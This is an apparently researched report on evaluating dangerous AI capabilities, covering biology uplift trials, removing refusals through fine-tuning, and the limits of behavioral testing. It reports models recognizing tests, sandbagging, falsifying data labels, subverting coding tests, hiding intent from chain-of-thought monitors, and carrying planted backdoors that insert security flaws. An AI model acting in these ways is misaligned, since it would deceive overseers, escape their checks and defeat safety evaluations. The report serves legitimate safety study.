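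More computation helped gpt-oss very little. On two biology tests, Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most popular answer, which didn't improve the scores. Letting the model choose the best of several next steps in the cyber puzzles produced only minor gains. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success on every puzzle, seven would be enough, so the estimate suggests that the model's chance on many of them was tiny. An attacker searching published code for flaws may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many against a live system would probably attract attention.

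How much a model gains from light training depends on what limited its performance. In biology, the model had a lot of ability that didn't show because it refused to answer, so removing the refusals raised one score from zero to above the experts' level. In cybersecurity, the model lacked general skills that a little more training couldn't supply.

Testers also have to decide when to stop. If the score is still rising with effort, the latest result understates what the model can do. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, but the limit may be the method's rather than the model's. None of the additional methods that Wallace and colleagues tried in cybersecurity improved the results by more than four percentage points, which is good evidence that more methods of the same kind wouldn't have helped. But they used simple tools throughout, and they acknowledge that software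 that divides work among several agents has improved results in other studies. Their training data also contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. In biology, they thought that restoring the hazardous texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have added knowledge that their fine-tuning couldn't.

Budgets often limit how thoroughly evaluators test a model. In the cyber tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, using general-purpose software that nobody had tuned for cybersecurity. Failure under those conditions is weaker evidence that a model can't do something than failure after months of specialist effort.

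### Whether real attackers could do as much

One objection to worst-case tests is that a laboratory's best effort overstates what a real attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods, internal biology datasets and the data behind the company's web research product. They note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has, even though the "High" threshold for biology concerns help to novices.

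This objection is mainly a reason not to be alarmed by a high score. It doesn't undermine a low one, because if OpenAI's specialists couldn't make a model dangerous, a less skilled attacker probably couldn't either. OpenAI concluded that the risk from gpt-oss was small, and testing with an unrealistically strong adversary made that conclusion more convincing.

The objection also assumes that attackers work alone and with today's tools. A novice doesn't need to know how to modify a model if someone else has published a modified version. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents will increasingly do the engineering for people who lack the skill. Attackers can also keep working on a published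 model for years after the laboratory's pre-release tests end, with better tools than the laboratory had.

The gpt-oss results give another reason to doubt that the need for expertise offers much protection in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement there to removing refusals and adding the web browser, rather than to the specialist training. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably have achieved much of the same improvement.

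## Trials with human participants

A model without safeguards may explain a laboratory procedure well, but someone still has to understand the explanation and carry it out. Uplift trials test how much a model helps people do this. Researchers give some participants access to AI models and others only the internet, then compare what each group manages to do.

### How a trial measures uplift

The organizers assign participants to the two groups at random. If people could choose, the most determined ones might all choose the AI models, and nobody could tell whether they succeeded because of the models or their determination. Participants then work on harmless tasks that require the same skills as steps toward a weapon. Ideally, the scorers don't know who was in which group, because a scorer who expects AI to help might judge the AI group's borderline results more generously. Participants always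 know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

Suppose 100 people try to bake croissants with a cookbook, and another 100 try with a cookbook and an AI model. Ten succeed in the first group and 20 in the second. Researchers can report the uplift as a difference of 10 percentage points or as a ratio of 2. Some report an odds ratio instead, which divides the successes per failure in the second group by those in the first. Here it is (20/80) / (10/90), or 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but it can be much larger when success is common. If 50 people had succeeded in the first group and 75 in the second, the ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio would be 3.

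A ratio alone isn't enough to judge the danger. If 1,000 people attempt something, doubling a success rate of 0.1 percent adds one success, while doubling a rate of 10 percent adds 100.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the tasks used unrelated materials so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

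All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which ran without their safety classifiers. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. For each task they received only a goal, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected both groups' samples under code names and shuffled them, so the scorers didn't know whose work they were scoring.

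The preregistered main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The counts for individual tasks in the table below are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) | Ratio of success rates (95 percent interval) |
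|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these results rules out that the models made no difference.

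### What nine completions can exclude

If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, its rate would have been 7.8 percent and the models would have appeared to help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The interval for the ratio is correspondingly wide, so the models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by two and a half.

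The result is weak evidence against the possibility that the models doubled each person's odds of completing the core tasks. Nine people completed them, four of them in the AI group. Exactly this split would occur 25 percent of the time if the models made no difference and 10.5 percent of the time if they doubled the odds. The likelihood ratio therefore favors no effect over a doubling by only about 2.4 to 1. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely would still put the chance of a doubling at 30 percent. The evidence against a tripling of the odds is stronger, at about 6 to 1.

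Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting doubled odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting tripled odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The trial is much more informative about the completion rate. Four completions among 77 people give a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 13 percent, so the great majority of similar novices would fail under these conditions, even with mid-2025 models. Five people succeeded with only the internet, although they had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain.

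### What forecasters expected

In a companion study, biology specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) forecast the trial's result. They expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The researchers had assumed even higher rates, 18.8 and 40.4 percent, when they chose the size of the trial.

The forecast for the internet group may have been about right. If the true rate were 12 percent, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9 percent of the time. But if the true rate for the AI group were 27 percent, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed only about one time in a million, so the forecasters greatly overestimated what novices could do with these models.

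The experts may still have been right about the ratio. A rise from 12 to 27 percent is a 2.25-fold uplift, which lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the experts exaggerated the uplift. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for each task's difficulty and each person's ability. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. The interval for the core tasks also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a separate calculation. The combined analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because the researchers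 designed it after seeing how few people had succeeded, although several alternative models gave broadly similar estimates.

The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. The combined uplift for three such tasks in a row would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, only if success at each task were independent of success at the others. In the trial, people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2 percent, or about one person in 76, but five people completed all three. This is partly because only people who had grown cells could try to produce the virus, and probably also because a few able people did well at everything. For the core tasks together, the statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

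The AI group also got further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The lead at 21 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the increased chance of a false positive.

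Together, these results make a small benefit more likely than no benefit. They are also evidence that counting only complete successes can miss help that might have led to success if the person had had more time.

### Choosing a task of the right difficulty

A trial can fail to detect uplift because its task is too hard, as the core tasks were here, or too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the three-day procedure.

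If the model made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur 26 percent of the time. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what the participants could have done alone. The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it. The second total doesn't add up, because one person without the model succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

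Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since uplift can't show up where most people succeed anyway. But the Cambridge trial suggests that if hardly anyone completes a task with AI either, even 153 participants may not be enough to detect uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend breaking a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, which would help with both problems.

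They go further and argue that uplift studies should focus on describing what people do, because participants vary too much for conventional significance tests. That seems too pessimistic, since a larger trial with a well-chosen task could measure a moderate effect. But observation did reveal things that a success rate would have missed. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

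### A much larger effect on computer-based tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, found far more uplift in a study with SecureBio and university researchers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists.

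Novices with AI models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The interval is well above 1, so the uplift is very unlikely to be due to chance, but novices with the models still got most answers wrong.

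On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without the models and 28 percent with them, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22 percent. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent without the models and 41 percent with them, and experts scored 31 percent. Experts did better than the assisted novices on a molecular biology test, scoring 33 percent to the novices' 25 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons don't show what they could have achieved with more time.

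Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models scored 49 percent, about twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, models scored 61 percent and assisted novices scored 42 percent. But assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

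The study's design was weaker than the Cambridge trial's. Only ten people, most of them paid staff, answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Comparing each person's results with and without AI controls for differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long task each.

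The models gave no uplift on one long virology task, where participants scored 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. Every participant had received the key scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the advantage of having a model. They also left out a required part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, the uplift from a model depends heavily on whether its user could have found the important source without it.

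The paper's abstract states that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information despite the models' safeguards. The main text makes a weaker claim, that 89.6 percent gave "no indication of difficulty". Participants who never mentioned a refusal may not have been asked about one, or may have asked the models something that no safeguard was meant to block. It is also unclear how many people the figure covers. The percentages in this part of the paper all fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. The finding gives reason to doubt that safeguards hindered these tasks, but it doesn't measure how the safeguards would respond to someone openly planning an attack.

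### Why the results differ

Chance probably isn't the whole explanation. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, as they did the odds of a correct answer at a computer, there would have been only about a 2 percent chance that four or fewer of the nine successful people came from the AI group.

Before the Cambridge trial, the researchers assumed that AI would help most with assembling DNA, raising the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 percent. The actual rates were 18 percent without the models and 16 percent with them. One likely reason is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the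 trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave incorrect advice and conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also show that the advice became more accurate between the two years.

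The pattern across tasks doesn't fit very well with the usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results, which is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires clean technique and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy. They didn't help with assembling DNA, although much of the difficulty there lies in choosing the right fragments and materials, which people can do at a desk. With differences this small, the pattern could be due to chance, but it agrees with the analysis of the conversations.

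Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defense because the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides some support for this, since 55 percent of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. Hong and colleagues call that rate much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53 percent when calculating the trial's size. But only 12 percent of the same group managed to produce the virus, so inexperience was a serious obstacle to the harder work, at least over eight weeks.

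The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a dish of cells can show details that a beginner wouldn't think to mention. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, but this isn't strong evidence that the models were useless, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, the AI group found the models less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

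Some of Scale AI's participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, which may have given them an advantage over the Cambridge novices. Even so, when participants with AI were 100 percent confident in an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A mistake that would lose one question on a written test can ruin several days' work in a laboratory, and the novice may not know which decision was at fault.

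Novices in a laboratory also have to notice for themselves which details matter. The writers of test questions have already done this for the model. Occasional mistakes also add up over a procedure with many steps, as in the simulated network attacks. The participants could try again, but they had only eight weeks.

### Newer models and other attackers

The trial's results apply to models that companies have since replaced. GPT-5 became available to the participants only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, compared with about 44 percent for o3, but how much more they would help a novice in a laboratory is unknown. Researchers would need trials with several generations of models to work out how laboratory success changes with test scores. The finding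 that 2026 models give better advice is a good reason to expect more uplift, but it doesn't measure uplift, because people can misunderstand or ignore correct advice.

The results also can't be extrapolated to trained biologists, who need less help but are better at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers. A model might therefore give them less uplift than it gives novices, or more. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers.

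Each participant in the trial worked alone for at most 156 hours, with no reading at home and no advice from other people. A group could work for years and give each task to whoever was best at it. A few participants seem to have done well at everything, so a group that selected its members would probably succeed more often than the average novice.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them, and the participants didn't have to work in secret. The completion rates therefore overestimate how often a novice starting from nothing would succeed. The measured uplift could overstate or understate the real uplift, because the trial didn't test whether a model helps someone buy equipment or set up a laboratory.

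Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A test closer to that case would give better-trained users newer models and specialized biology software, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have come out yet.

Such trials are slow to organize. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and helped to set up the Cambridge trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 participants. The results came out six months after the last session. Such studies can cost millions of dollars, but METR says the main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can run the operation well. Now that a team has done one trial, METR thinks future ones could be faster without being less rigorous, but organizers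 will still have to work out how to teach novices to get the most from each new model.

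## What outputs alone cannot show

Suppose a tester asks three models to translate a Welsh letter, and all three reply "I can't translate this." The first model never learned Welsh. The second can translate Welsh but has learned to decline requests about private letters. The third translates Welsh letters for ordinary users but gives this reply whenever it recognizes a test. The tester can't tell from the replies which model is which.

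The difference matters once people start using the models. The first can't reveal the letter's contents to anyone, and the second won't until someone removes or bypasses its refusals. The third will translate the next letter a real user sends.

With refusals removed, the second model translates the letter, but the first and third still fail. Sending more letters won't distinguish these two if the third recognizes every letter as a test. If two models give the same replies with the same probabilities to every tested prompt, every possible test result is equally probable for both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many prompts the test contains. The models may still behave differently on any untested prompt.

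Testers can cover more kinds of request by adding prompts. More prompts don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because every added prompt is also part of a test.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built models with a hidden difference of this kind. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A few prompts that said 2024 would have revealed the flaws, but a tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers knew which year to try because they had chosen it.

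Models can differ in ways their outputs don't show, even if none of them is deceptive. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers when one uses a general rule and the other a shortcut that fails in new situations. For example, a model that recognizes dangerous biology and a model that reacts to the word "pathogen" will both refuse a list of blunt requests. Evaluators could distinguish them with LatchBio's tasks, which concealed the hazard behind ordinary wording.

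### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it. Statements are the easiest of the three to measure because many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and a judge model can search it for remarks about being tested.

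OpenAI published several such measurements with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that placed the model in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. The others come from a simulation in which OpenAI had models continue real coding tasks from its staff.

| Setting | Model | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
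| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The last row is a useful baseline because that work was real, so any apparent mention of a test there means either that the model was mistaken or that the judge misread its reasoning. Astra mentioned a test about 13 times as often in the simulation, which suggests that it noticed something artificial. Other models did the original work, so part of the gap may come from differences between models.

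OpenAI therefore prefers another measure, in which a judge model compares the real and simulated versions of a task and must pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, and 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is an older model, and Astra may detect signs that it misses.

Awareness rates vary greatly between tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The average was 2.7 percent when the cue under study came from the user and 0.9 percent when it came from a tool. A high rate in Apollo's environments therefore doesn't mean that models recognize every test. Even when the rate is low, models may recognize many tests, because they can do so without writing anything about it.

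### Whether awareness changes behavior

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* reviews studies in which models that mention a test tend to refuse more and get better safety scores. This correlation could arise even if awareness doesn't cause the refusals, because a crude request for bomb instructions both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Experiments that change awareness directly are better evidence of whether it affects behavior. In one, researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

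Other experiments point to a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. The two results are compatible if a model that recognizes a test acts on that recognition whether or not it writes it down. Altering the model's internal signals could then change its answers much more than editing the written remarks would.

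A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behavior look worse than it would be in real use. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. This is one reason it is hard to interpret AISI's finding that Astra attacked software suppliers in a simulation.

OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better in the coding simulation because it was aware of being tested. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, which was 53 percent fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognized tests without saying so.

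A tester can make a similar correction to a null result. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs but mentions being tested in 411 of them. Applied to all 1,000 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the harm rate. But only the other 589 runs can represent behavior outside tests, and they give a bound of about 0.51 percent. The correction is small if the model recognized none of those 589 as tests. If it recognized all of them without saying so, the runs put no limit on its harm rate in real use.

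In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a model's stated awareness of being tested had made the tests unreliable.

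### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Its results would look the same as if the testers had failed to draw out its full ability. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor that sees only a model's actions can't conclusively distinguish deliberate failure from lack of ability. So far, Astra is known to have sandbagged undetected only when OpenAI instructed it to.

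The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, show how hard the question is to settle. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that the model's scores on OpenAI's high-level biology tests fell slightly and that two experts found it weak at devising threats. SecureBio found both improvements and declines, while another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and was, in effect, sandbagging.

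That guess fits the results, but so do less dramatic explanations, and the scores alone can't separate them. The evaluators used different tests, and a new model can improve at some skills while getting worse at others. OpenAI had also made the new model more cautious about high-risk requests, which would lower its scores on any test where that caution was active.

Sandbagging can only lower a score, so a developer needs further evidence before relying on a low one.

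### Kaur's bottleneck argument

Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy for all tests as soon as it infers that it is being tested. Whether the model is acceptable or dangerous then affects the results only by affecting which policy it adopts. More tests can only reveal more about that policy, so they cannot show more about the model's true condition than the policy itself would.

This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If S is the model's true condition, P is its policy in tests, and R₁ to Rₙ are the results, then:

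I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ I(S; P)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of tests, n.

For example, suppose an acceptable model passes every test, while a dangerous model has a 90 percent chance of adopting a policy that also passes every test and otherwise fails the first one. Passing 50 tests is then only 1.11 times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one, so a regulator who started at even odds would still put the chance of danger at 47 percent. If each test instead had an independent 10 percent chance of catching a dangerous model, passing all 50 would be about 194 times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one.

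In the first case, the tests provide about 0.05 bits of information on average, whereas settling a question with even odds takes one bit. Once the system passes the first test, passing the other 49 adds no reassurance.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely dangerous models are to adopt the concealing policy. If that chance were only 10 percent, passing would favor "acceptable" by 10 to 1. The limit also doesn't apply if the model fails to recognize some of the tests, or if testers have evidence the policy doesn't control, such as from examining the model's internal workings. Kaur says the argument is a reason to expect that adaptive testing may not escape the limits on null results, but not a proof. Nobody has measured how often real models adopt a single policy of this kind.

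### Redwood Research on scheming

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* raises a similar concern about scheming, in which a model with badly wrong goals tries to subvert the measures meant to control it. In this kind of red-teaming, testers search for situations in which the model does something terrible, and the developer releases the model if the testers find nothing alarming enough.

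Redwood describes a hypothetical developer who wants a procedure that blocks 95 percent of scheming models but only 10 percent of the rest. A scheming model would then pass 5 percent of the time and any other model 90 percent, so a non-scheming model would be 18 times as likely to pass (Redwood rounds this to 20). If the developer initially put the chance of scheming at 20 percent, a pass would reduce it to about 1.4 percent.

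Redwood thinks this kind of testing could plausibly cut the odds of scheming by a factor of 2, but that a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. A factor of 2 would lower the probability of scheming only from 20 to 11 percent. Even a method that gave the right verdict 90 percent of the time, for both scheming and non-scheming models, would cut the odds by a factor of only 9 and leave the probability at 2.7 percent. Any plausible way for the method to fail therefore greatly weakens the conclusion.

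Redwood is pessimistic partly because a capable scheming model might look harmless in tests, either by recognizing artificial situations or by misbehaving too rarely for testers to notice. Training the model on similar tests makes this worse, since it may learn to be careful only in situations that resemble them. But developers have good reason to train models this way, because it helps them resist jailbreaks.

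Another reason is that models without hidden goals also do strange things. A security flaw in a model's code may be sabotage or an honest mistake. Testers who search harder with automated methods will probably find inputs that make almost any model behave badly. Nobody knows how much bad behavior to expect from a model that isn't scheming, so testers have nothing to compare their results with. Redwood adds that a developer that wants to release a model could interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

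Redwood still recommends some red-teaming. For a reasonable developer in a hurry, it suggests putting three times as much effort into other control techniques as into red-teaming. Those techniques aim to prevent a catastrophe even if the model is scheming. The factors of 2 and 10 are judgments rather than measurements, and they apply to models that can plan and conceal their behavior reliably. For a model that can't do this, passing the same tests would be better evidence.

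### Misuse and positive findings

Both arguments are weaker when the danger comes from people misusing a model. A model without hidden goals can still help someone build a weapon if it answers their questions. Testers can send the same requests a misuser would, and if the model treats testers and misusers alike, the usual limits of sample size and coverage apply. Evaluation awareness can still distort the result if the model refuses more often in tests, which it can do without scheming.

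Neither argument undermines a positive finding. A model that repeatedly gives dangerous help has shown that it can, whatever policy it follows in tests. In the bottleneck example, a single failure proved the model was dangerous, even though 50 passes proved almost nothing. The data processing inequality limits how informative tests are on average, but a rare result can still be decisive.

A positive finding can be strong evidence for one claim but weak evidence for another. If an elaborate jailbreak produces a dangerous answer, that shows the safeguards can fail, but it is weak evidence of scheming because the same attack might work on any model. Redwood thinks red-teaming could provide very strong evidence of scheming if a model, given an apparent chance to escape, took a series of incriminating actions, such as attacking software, lying about it and trying to contact other copies of itself.

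### Reading the model's reasoning

The chain of thought is the most widely used supplement to outputs. For OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one language model to read the reasoning of others, and it detected cases of subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The reasoning often included explicit plans to misbehave. When the researchers penalized such reasoning during training, most of the misbehavior continued, but the intent behind it no longer appeared in the reasoning. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

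OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, so avoiding such pressure, as it had earlier advised, may not be enough to prevent the problem.

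Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious even to a monitor that can't see the reasoning. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and when it writes none, a monitor can check only its actions.

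This weakens one of the results in Astra's favor, the 53 percent drop in serious flags in the coding simulation. OpenAI identified misbehavior there by judging the chain of thought, so some of the drop could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior is now weaker evidence of good behavior than it was for earlier models, though an incriminating one is still strong evidence of misbehavior.

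Outside evaluators also need permission to read a model's reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so its awareness figures compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

### Examining and altering activations

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize a particular state from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Barez and colleagues report using probes to predict whether the hidden trigger was active in models like those of Hubinger and colleagues. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe would score the one with the trigger higher more than 99 percent of the time. Unlike a tester looking for an unknown behavior, however, the researchers knew the behavior existed because they had planted it.

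Probes can also learn to detect something other than what they were meant to detect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets but did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B labeled nearly everything harmless, correctly classifying 94.6 percent of unfamiliar harmless requests but recognizing only 0.4 percent of the malicious requests in AdvBench.

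To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the innocent requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had mostly learned how malicious requests in their training data were phrased. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

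Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a narrow set of examples, and a broader set might well produce a better probe. Their result also concerns malicious requests rather than deception. But probes for evaluation awareness may have the same weakness, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that a prompt's format can skew their results.

Testers can also alter a model's activations and see how its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who did this so that a model behaved more as it would in real use. If a model became more harmful after such a change, that would suggest that its recognition of the test had been restraining it, but the change might instead have weakened its refusals directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier experiments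 the effects of such changes varied in size and direction from one model to another.

### Further training and training data

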